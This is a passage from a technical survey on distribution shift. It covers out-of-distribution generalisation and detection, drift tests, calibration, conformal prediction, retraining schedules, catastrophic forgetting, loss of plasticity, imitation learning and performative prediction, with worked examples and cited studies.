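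This last advantage also explains why the results do not conflict with the argument that training data cannot determine what happens outside it. The games respond to every action, so the player can collect data from the new conditions before it has to perform well in them. A classifier that receives slides from an unfamiliar hospital gets no feedback when it labels a tumour as healthy tissue, and more computation can't determine which of two rules holds there. In January 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* objected that the original ARC tasks had a very specific structure, with a simplest rule to find and a single correct solution. ARC-AGI-3 is less restricted, but ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world.

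On this evidence, the simple form of Marcus's claim, that a network cannot get past the edge of its training space, does not fit systems that can explore, take notes and write programs, though it still describes the image models well. Chollet's view that new tasks require adaptation on the spot fits the ARC results better than dense sampling alone does. But this adaptation has improved much faster than his foundation expected, and broad training probably supplied much of the skill.

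### What evidence would separate the explanations

A removal experiment would be the most direct test. Researchers would train a large model without grid games, puzzles and their solutions, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP without renditions, and compare it with a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. If the score on new games collapsed and stayed low whatever the reasoning effort, coverage would be the main explanation. If it fell only slightly, the model must have learned its procedures from other data, and removing computer code or mathematics might show which. To measure how much search contributes, researchers would keep the model fixed and limit its attempts, memory and feedback separately. The comparison of the two harnesses is a start, but it changes several things at once.

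An easier method is to measure how similar each test task is to its nearest neighbour in the training data and check whether accuracy falls as similarity decreases, as it did for CLIP. If a model has learned a general procedure, its accuracy should fall much less, at least until the tasks get harder for some other reason.

Both methods require access to the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had it because LAION is public, but they still needed a second study to discover that the first had failed to remove millions of sketches. The leading language models are trained on secret data, which may include many tasks generated by other models, and removing one type of material would mean paying to repeat much of the training. Outsiders can't tell whether a test task was absent, rare or common in the training data. They can write new tasks and keep them private, as the ARC designers do,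 but a company that has generated millions of similar tasks may have trained its model on the same kinds of problem without ever seeing the test. Unless the company publishes what it trained on, outsiders depend on accidental clues such as Gemini's colour code.

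## Can a system tell that it has left its training domain?

A deployed model will meet inputs unlike any in its training data, however broad that data is. The harm would be limited if the system detected these inputs and declined to answer, but an ordinary classifier gives a frozen mango or a slide from a new hospital one of its usual labels. Developers therefore add monitors that check for changes in the inputs, the model's outputs or its error rate.

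### Comparing old inputs with new ones

Drift detection means statistical testing for a change in incoming data or in a model's error. A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with inputs from the training data. For a single measurement, such as the softness of mangoes, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_P(z)$ be the share of old mangoes with softness up to $z$, and $F_Q(z)$ the same share among the new ones. The test uses the largest gap between the two,

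$$Z=\sup_z |F_P(z)-F_Q(z)|,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With $K$ measurements there are $K$ tests, and the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each to $5\%/K$, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

Images have many pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing for a shift. They altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing some images of one class. The best method overall ran a separate test on each of the ten class probabilities that an ordinary image classifier outputs. They also trained a domain classifier to tell old images from new ones, using half of each batch. This method signals a shift if the classifier's accuracy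 on the other half is significantly better than 50%. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the shift.

| Number of new images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

When researchers altered only a tenth of the images, tests on the classifier's outputs detected the change in 25% of trials with 100 images and 66% of trials with 10,000. A new kind of input that makes up a small part of the traffic is therefore hard to detect this way.

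### Harmless alarms and silent failures

With enough data, a two-sample test can detect differences that have no effect on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also detected a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to follow the same distribution. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

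One proposed way to find out whether a shift is harmful is to label only the images that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and check the model on those. In experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. The check relies on the harm showing up in the images that look most unusual.

Data that arrive in sequence cause more false alarms. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that developers train a car's vision model on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a single trip usually has only one kind of weather. A test that compared one trip with the whole training set would raise an alarm on almost every trip, even in weather that the training set covers well.

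The opposite failure is worse. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, as Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues note in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. No test on unlabelled mangoes can then detect it, however many the buyer measures. A milder version occurred at the flux towers, where the rule linking inputs to outputs changed noticeably at sites whose inputs hardly changed.

### Confidence, distance and density

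A test on a batch can't determine whether one particular case is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection instead gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. A common score is the model's confidence, $\max_c p(c\mid x)$, the probability it gives to its preferred class. Another is the distance from the input's features to the nearest class,

$$\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c),$$

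where $e(x)$ is the activity in the network's last hidden layer, $\mu_c$ is its average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, so that a difference counts for less in directions where the features vary a lot. One can also train a generative model to estimate the density $p(x)$, roughly how common such an input was in training.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a monitor needs the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and that none of these quantities measures it. Confidence measures how much better one known label fits than the others. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be confident that an airplane is a dog if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

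In a test of 14 image models trained on ImageNet, confidence and similar scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The scores also flagged familiar photographs that contain several objects, which get low confidence because more than one label fits. They barely separated these photographs from images of unknown classes, ranking the two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

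A model can become more confident as an input moves further from its training data, partly because of how networks extrapolate. Far from the data, the output of a ReLU network follows a straight line, so the gap between its scores for two classes usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 5 corresponds to a confidence of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 to 99.995%.

The distance score fails when the network's features leave out what makes the new input different. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used the score to detect dogs. It ranked a dog as less familiar than a known image 53.7% of the time, because the training task hadn't required the features that separate dogs from cats. Even when the features capture the difference, most of them are irrelevant to it and add noise. Using only the most informative features improved the score's performance by over 10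 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for detecting one kind of image made detection of other kinds worse.

A less accurate density model can be better at detecting unfamiliar cases, as Li and colleagues illustrate with normal distributions. Familiar cases have mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases gives an unfamiliar case a lower density than a familiar one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, does so 92% of the time because it treats larger values as less likely. If the unfamiliar cases had mean −2 instead, the same wrong model would do so only 8% of the time. The best score depends on what the unfamiliar cases look like, and the training data don't contain that information.

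Developers can include examples of unfamiliar inputs in training and train the model either to label them "other" or to be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to label cups and skyscrapers "other". It also labelled bottles and cans "other", but not hamsters and mice. Training another network to be uncertain about outliers improved its detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%.

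Their criticism rules out a general guarantee, but the scores can still be useful. Larger models trained on broader data are better at detecting unfamiliar images, although the improvement is slow on the hardest test sets. Accepting an example from outside the training data can also be the right decision. When a language model trained on MultiNLI was tested on SNLI, a similar collection with the same three labels, a detector using the scores accepted over 95% of the examples. The model may well have answered many of those correctly, so flagging them would have been a mistake.

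### Calibration and disagreement among models

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Developers often adjust a model's calibration after training, for example by dividing its scores by a constant fitted to held-out data. That constant suits the distribution of the held-out data. The mango classifier was well calibrated the year before the poor harvest, but afterwards it still gave 60% when the correct figure was 86%.

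Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods of estimating uncertainty on a large scale under shift. Adjustment after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well. The simplest of these is an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting points. Its total uncertainty has two parts:

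$$H\big(\overline{p}\big)=\overline{H(p)}+I,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the bar marks an average over the networks. The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and $I$ measures their disagreement. Suppose two networks each give a mango a 50% chance of being good. The total is 1 bit, and none of it is disagreement. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but now 0.92 of the 1 bit is disagreement, which suggests that the training data did not settle the answer.

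Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs remain. When they fitted the last layer of a network to pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. The objection is convincing when enough data would determine a model's parameters. But even unlimited data from the training range don't determine how a flexible network behaves outside that range, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained did disagree more on unusual images. Networks with the same architecture and training data can still make the same error, however. In the sine experiment, every tanh network in an ensemble would level off outside the training range, and networks trained on the skin-cancer photographs would probably all rely on the doctors' ink.

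### When is detection possible at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that studied CLIP, asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method could work in general. In their set-up, a learner receives $n$ labelled cases from the training distribution and none from elsewhere. It must produce a rule that assigns familiar cases to their classes and rejects unfamiliar ones. Each possible situation pairs a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if some method's average error approaches that of the best available rule as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

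Detection is not learnable if it must work in every possible situation, except in the trivial case where all available rules accept the same inputs. The training distribution and the distribution of unfamiliar cases may overlap, and the best decision for an input that occurs in both depends on how common it is among the unfamiliar cases.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible when the distributions have no inputs in common. This holds under three conditions:

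- for every input, at least one available rule rejects it
- the class of rules has a finite VC dimension
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

Neural networks normally meet these conditions if their inputs can vary continuously. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this gives no assurance that detection can be learned from a realistic amount of data.

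Detection can be learned in some settings. Suppose the inputs are bounded and the training distribution is one of a finite list. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single rule can come close to the lowest possible error both on familiar cases and on every kind of unfamiliar case that might appear alongside them. Fang, Li and colleagues extended the theory to scores that rank inputs by familiarity in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

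Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that a somewhat stronger assumption makes detection possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the learner can accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are sufficiently smooth and don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have properties like these.

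The number of examples needed to fill the familiar region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as in the earlier calculation about dense sampling. An unfamiliar case also has to differ from the familiar ones in the measurements that the detector uses. To detect frozen mangoes, for example, the buyer would have to measure something besides colour and softness, such as temperature in transit.

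### Waiting for the true answers

Monitoring the error rate avoids these problems because it eventually reveals any shift that lowers accuracy, including concept shift. But it requires the true answers. A weather service gets them within hours or days, while a hospital that predicts readmission within 15 days must wait 15 days. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

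Even with prompt answers, detection takes time. Suppose a model's accuracy has been $p_0$ and falls to $p_1$. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the fall after about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

labelled cases. For a fall from 95% to 92%, this gives about 380. A clinic that confirms 50 diagnoses a day would have enough in about eight days.

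Suppose accuracy stays at 95% on familiar cases, but 1% of cases come from a new regime where the model is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to $0.99\times 95\%+0.01\times 40\%=94.45\%$. Detecting this drop takes about 10,000 labelled cases, or 200 days at the clinic. By then the clinic will have seen about 100 patients from the new regime, and the model will have misdiagnosed about 60 of them.

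The delay is much shorter if the clinic records which group each patient belongs to. At least two errors among four patients from the new regime would trigger an alarm at the 5% level, and the chance of this is 82% if the model's accuracy on them is 40%. Four such patients arrive in about 400 cases. If the clinic watches 100 groups at once, it needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but eight patients per group are still enough. However, a new regime may not match any group that someone thought to record.

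Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. If a system runs an independent test every week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but delays the detection of real shifts.

### Conformal prediction

A system can attach a reliable margin of error to every answer instead of trying to detect a shift. Conformal prediction does this by giving a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

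Suppose the buyer has a model that predicts sweetness on a scale from 0 to 100. She takes 99 mangoes that were not in the training data and sorts the model's errors on them by size. If the 90th smallest error is 8 points, she reports every new prediction as a range of plus or minus 8 points. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, she uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error.

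If the next mango comes from the same distribution, the model's error on it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99 errors. So it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

The ranking argument fails under distribution shift. Suppose the ranges contain the true sweetness for 90.5% of dry-season mangoes and 40% of rainy-season ones, and 1% of the calibration mangoes come from the rainy season. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but it drops to about 65% when half of the purchases are rainy-season fruit.

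Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, corrected for this with importance weights $w(x)$. For a new input $x$, the error of calibration case $i$ counts with weight

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j)+w(x)}.$$

The remaining weight, which belongs to the new case, counts as an infinite error. The margin is the smallest error at which the total weight of all errors up to that size reaches $1-\alpha$. If the 99 calibration mangoes have weight 1 each and the new one has weight 12, the calibration errors have only $99/111\approx 89\%$ of the weight. No finite margin reaches 90%, so the range covers every possible answer. The system has in effect abstained, which seems right for a mango so unlike the calibration set.

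The correction is exact only with the true weights, which people usually have to estimate. Like other forms of importance weighting, it can't handle a change in the rule or a regime that was absent from training.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped all assumptions about the shift and used feedback instead. After each case, their method changes the miss rate at which it sets the next range:

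$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the range missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next range, while a success narrows it slightly. Adding up the steps over $T$ cases gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The bound holds because $\alpha_t$ can't move far outside the interval from 0 to 1. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the range covers every answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above one, the range is empty and always misses, which brings $\alpha_t$ back down. With $\alpha=\alpha_1=10\%$, $\gamma=0.01$ and 10,000 cases, the actual miss rate is within about 0.9 points of 10%, however the data change.

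This guarantee applies only to the long-run average, and the misses can be very unevenly distributed. If a regime makes up 1% of the traffic, the system can miss every case in it and use only a tenth of the permitted misses. The method also widens its range only after a miss. Starting from $\alpha_t=10\%$, it can take twelve misses in a row before the range covers everything, which may be acceptable for daily electricity demand but not for a car approaching a pedestrian. Average coverage also doesn't make the ranges informative. A system could achieve 90% by giving a range that includes every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time.

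### What to do after an alarm

Detecting an unfamiliar case helps only if the system can then do something safer than trust the model. It can abstain, use a simpler method or hand the case to a person. Each option has drawbacks, and a weak detector makes them worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, roughly the average that Li and colleagues found for confidence scores. It flags 495 familiar cases and 40 unfamiliar ones. A person would have to examine all 535 to find those 40, and the detector would miss the other 60.

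Sinha and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system instead of by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a delivery drone's vision model fails to recognise new kinds of objects. Missing an unfamiliar bird far away hardly matters, but missing a nearby tree can cause a crash. An error on a single image may be tolerable at low speed but fatal at high speed, when there would also be no time to hand control to a person. The monitor must therefore consider what the drone is about to do, and it can use information that the vision model lacks, such as readings from other sensors.

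Abstaining is easier for some machines than for others. A household robot can leave an unfamiliar object alone rather than risk dropping it, or compare its planned grip with one calculated by an older method. A flying drone has to do something, so its designers must choose a fallback in advance. If it lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable, it may come down on a busy road that it can no longer see properly. A drone can trigger fewer alarms by avoiding situations for which it has little data, such as sharp manoeuvres.

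Sinha and colleagues say researchers have largely neglected how to connect monitors to fallbacks and prove the result safe in systems this complex. A system can detect a problem without changing its behavior, as the Waymo cars did when they detected water on the road and drove on.

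## What does repeated retraining on newly gathered data do to a model?

Developers usually respond to changing conditions by collecting newer data and training again, either on a fixed schedule or when a monitor raises an alarm. They can train a new model from scratch on all the data collected so far, train a new one on a recent window of data, or continue training the existing model on the newest data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common choice for neural networks is to discard the old one and train from scratch on old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time. The alternatives are cheaper, but training on a recent window discards older data, and continued training can damage the model.

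### How far back should the data go?

Suppose the average sweetness of the importer's mangoes drifts by $v$ a week. The buyer tastes one mango a week, which tells her the current average with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. She estimates this week's average from her last $W$ tastings. Those tastings are about $W/2$ weeks old on average, so her estimate lags behind the truth by about $vW/2$. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to $\sigma^2/W$. Her expected squared error is therefore

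$$\text{error}(W)\approx\frac{v^2W^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{W}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

$$W^*=\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{v^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $v=0.01$, the best window is about 27 weeks, and the error is about 0.055. A 10-week window gives an error of 0.10 because it contains too few tastings, and a 100-week window gives 0.26 because most of its tastings are out of date. Adding a thousand older records to the buyer's average increases the error, but collecting more tastings per week reduces it. With ten a week, the best window shrinks to about 13 weeks and the error to 0.012.

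The estimate also gets less accurate over time. If she keeps using it for another 30 weeks without recalculating it, the lag grows by 0.3 and the error rises from 0.055 to about 0.23.

The floor of 0.055 applies to averaging. If the drift is steady, the buyer can instead fit a straight line to her records and use its value for this week. That estimate has no lag, and its error is about $4\sigma^2/W$, which falls to 0.004 with a thousand weeks of records. Steady drift is another structural assumption, though, and if the drift reverses, the line will continue in the old direction for a while.

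The best window is different for other kinds of change. After a sudden jump, the ideal window contains only data from after the jump, but the buyer has to wait until she has enough of it. If sweetness jumps by 0.2, it takes about 25 weeks before an average of only the new tastings is more accurate than the old estimate. If earlier conditions return, as seasons do, a window of a few months can drop the last rainy season's data just before the next rainy season starts.

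### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Continuing to train an existing network on new data does not fully avoid the problem of choosing a window, because the network can lose skills it learned from the old data, even when they are still needed. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because each training step changes the parameters to reduce only the error on the current data. The network uses the same parameters for old cases, so these changes can make it worse at handling them.

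The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored old cases into the new training data. Other methods restrict how the network can change. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, describe how elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods tested in *Wild-Time*, does this. It assumes that moving the parameters $\theta$ away from their values $\theta^*$ after an earlier task raises the error on that task roughly in proportion to

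$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $F_i$ measures how much the earlier task depends on parameter $i$. Adding this sum to the training objective makes important parameters harder to change. Knowledge distillation restricts the outputs instead, by penalising the network when its answers differ from those it gave before.

Protecting a model too strongly against forgetting can stop it from improving. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes boxes whose contents vary, so it has to work out each box's centre of mass from how the box moves. If the mix of boxes shifts gradually, a robot with weak protection forgets how to push the kinds of box it no longer meets. But strong protection keeps it from improving on kinds that used to be rare and are now common, because its earlier, poor solution for them is protected too. Mitchell and colleagues also complain that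 researchers test most methods only on sequences of classification tasks with sharp boundaries between them, whereas the mix of boxes changes gradually.

### A language model updated every month

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on data in chronological order. The researchers divided English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first month. They then trained it on the other months one at a time, bringing the total to 440 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, on the data available at each date. Together, these used 1,160 billion tokens and about 2.6 times as much computation as the continually trained model.

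After each update, they measured how well the model predicted held-out text from earlier months, the current month and later months. The table gives the average difference in log-perplexity from a model trained on all months up to July 2024. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower values are better. A difference of 0.08 means that perplexity is about 8% higher.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
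|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data, elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half new data, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, smaller training steps over time | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| New model every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The model trained only on new data forgot the most but was best at predicting the current month and future months. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting, though it made those predictions modestly worse. Giving every month an equal share of the training budget did less well on current text, since by the hundredth month only 1% of the budget goes to new data. Garg and colleagues had recommended equal shares in *TiC-CLIP*, a similar benchmark for CLIP-type image models. Li and colleagues think their result differs because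 they had about ten times as many time steps.

With half replay and gradually smaller training steps, the updated model matched or beat the series of new models on nearly every measure of general web text. Part of its advantage comes from being at most a month old, while the latest new model could be almost two years old. By the end, it had also trained on twice as many tokens as the last new model. With 220 billion tokens in total, the half-replay model still lagged by 0.024 on earlier months.

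The best amount of replay depended on the subject. On documentation for the current version of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, less replay was better. Training only on new data scored −0.002, half replay 0.032 and equal shares 0.119, where lower is better. Web pages from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them only takes up training time. On questions and answers about mathematics, more replay was better, with scores of 0.030 for new data only, −0.008 for half replay and −0.025 for equal shares. This agrees with the window formula, in which a larger drift $v$ makes the best window shorter. A general language model covers subjects that drift at very different rates, so a single replay ratio is a compromise.

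On 22 standard tests of general ability, none of the updating methods beat retraining from scratch on all the data. The updated models scored between 48.8% and 50.1%, compared with 50.6% for the latest model trained from scratch. Li and colleagues suggest that starting from the 2013 model may have held the updated models back. When they continued training that model on all the later months at once, so that it could not forget one month while learning the next, it scored 49.9%.

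### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with a long series of small tasks built from ImageNet. They trained a fairly small convolutional network to tell apart two classes of object, such as cats and houses, tested it on new images of those classes, and then trained the same network on the next pair. They picked the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. Forgetting could not lower the scores because they tested the network on each task right after training it on that task.

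*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the preprint of the study, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and the network went through the training images 250 times. The team repeated the experiment 30 times for each setting and found the same pattern with many architectures and training methods, although the decline started sooner with some than with others.

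A second experiment compared updating a network with retraining it from scratch. An 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 classes of CIFAR-100 photographs, then 10, then 15, until it had all 100. It kept training on the old classes along with the new ones, so it differed from a network trained from scratch on the same images only in its history. The updated network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after about 40 classes. With all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

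The researchers then trained a simulated robot ant to walk by reinforcement learning and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. An agent's own behavior changes the data it learns from, so the distribution of that data can shift even if the environment stays the same.

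The networks' weights kept growing, and many units became inactive on almost every input. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training case gets no correction from the usual training procedure, so it tends to stay inactive. The remaining units also became more alike, so the networks had fewer distinct features.

These changes suggest remedies. A penalty on large weights kept the image network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb, which adds small random changes to the weights, also worked well on that network, but it only reduced the loss of learning ability in the growing CIFAR-100 task. Continual backpropagation, the researchers' own method, worked best in both experiments. At each step, it resets a tiny share of the least used units to random values. Some popular techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

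How much this matters for large models is uncertain. The ImageNet tasks were largely unrelated to each other, and Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study with language models would cost too much. In *TiC-LM*, a model updated 113 times on related data predicted current text about as well as newly trained models did. This suggests that plasticity can last through many such updates, though the benchmark did not test that directly.

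### When does retraining repay its cost?

Computation is only part of the cost of retraining. Somebody has to collect and label data, check the new model and deploy it, and the new model may have faults that the old one lacked. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up both sides over $T$ periods:

$$\text{total cost}\;\propto\;\alpha\,r+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{error}_t .$$

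Here $r$ is the number of times the developers retrain, and $\text{error}_t$ is the error rate of the model in use during period $t$. The ratio $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

One of the seven datasets is used to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. If retraining once costs as much as errors on 10% of one period's predictions ($\alpha=0.1$), the best schedule in hindsight retrains 5.6 times on average and achieves 83% accuracy. If $\alpha=0.9$, the best schedule never retrains, and accuracy is 66%. ADWIN, a common drift detector, triggered about one retraining in either case because it ignores cost.

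Regol and colleagues instead use a handful of past models to forecast how accurate the current model and possible new ones will be, and they retrain if doing so lowers the predicted total cost. On the electricity data, their method retrained an average of 2.5 times at the low retraining cost and 0.1 times at the high one. It had the lowest total cost of the practical methods on six datasets and came a close second on flight delays. It still fell well short of the ideal at the low retraining cost, with 75% accuracy. Such forecasts extrapolate from past changes, so they are probably least reliable when the data start changing in a new way.

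They also show that if one more period of data changes a model's error by at most $L$, whichever period the model is tested on, the best schedule retrains at most $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ times. With $\alpha=0.9$, $L=0.01$ and $T=10$ periods, the limit is about 0.5, so the best schedule never retrains.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, which is to retrain when

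$$\Pr(\text{shift})>\frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of keeping an outdated model}}.$$

If retraining costs \$2,000 and an outdated model would cost \$10,000 in errors, a 20% probability of a shift is enough to justify retraining. This holds only if the new model is better, which it may not be just after a sudden shift, when the developers have very little data from the new conditions.

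### Gathering data for systems that act

A model's actions partly determine which situations it encounters. In imitation learning, a model learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert's recorded actions. The records contain only situations the expert encountered. When the model makes a small steering error, it drifts slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples and is more likely to err again.

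Suppose the model chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of the expert's route, and that everything goes wrong after the first error. An error at step $t$ of $T$ then spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and $T=100$, that is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a general upper limit of $\varepsilon T^2$ on the extra cost and examples in which the cost grows with the square of $T$.

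Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes where the data come from. The first model trains on the expert's own runs. That model then acts, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The researchers add these labelled situations to the earlier data, train a new model on all of it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the best of the models has a total cost $J$ of at most

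$$J(\text{model})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The limit on the extra cost is of order $\varepsilon T$ only under two conditions. First, the expert has to label the situations the learner reaches, and a single model has to be able to imitate those labels well, because $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best such model over all the situations visited. Second, mistakes have to be recoverable, so that $u$ stays small however long the task is. If one wrong turn takes a car over a cliff, $u$ is of order $T$ and the limit is of order $\varepsilon T^2$ again.

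Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the car can fall off. A simple model trained to copy a human's steering kept falling off no matter how many of the human's laps it trained on, because the laps were much alike and hardly ever showed a recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the car almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a model trained only on an expert's games often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, and adding more of those games did not help. With DAgger, the training data came to include examples of being stuck, and the model learned to get out.

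The expert's data contained few or no examples of recovering from mistakes, so the learner had to make mistakes before anyone could record how to correct them. This does no harm on a simulated track, but a company with a fleet of cars on public roads can't let them run into trouble just to collect labels.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Some predictions change the outcomes they predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). To the bank's staff, the effect can look like ordinary distribution shift, and they may respond by repeatedly retraining on data that earlier models helped produce.

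If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, then each round of retraining chooses

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss on case $Z$. The researchers prove that this converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl everywhere) and if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the distribution. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Where it does settle, the model is the best one for the data it produces itself, and they call it performatively stable.

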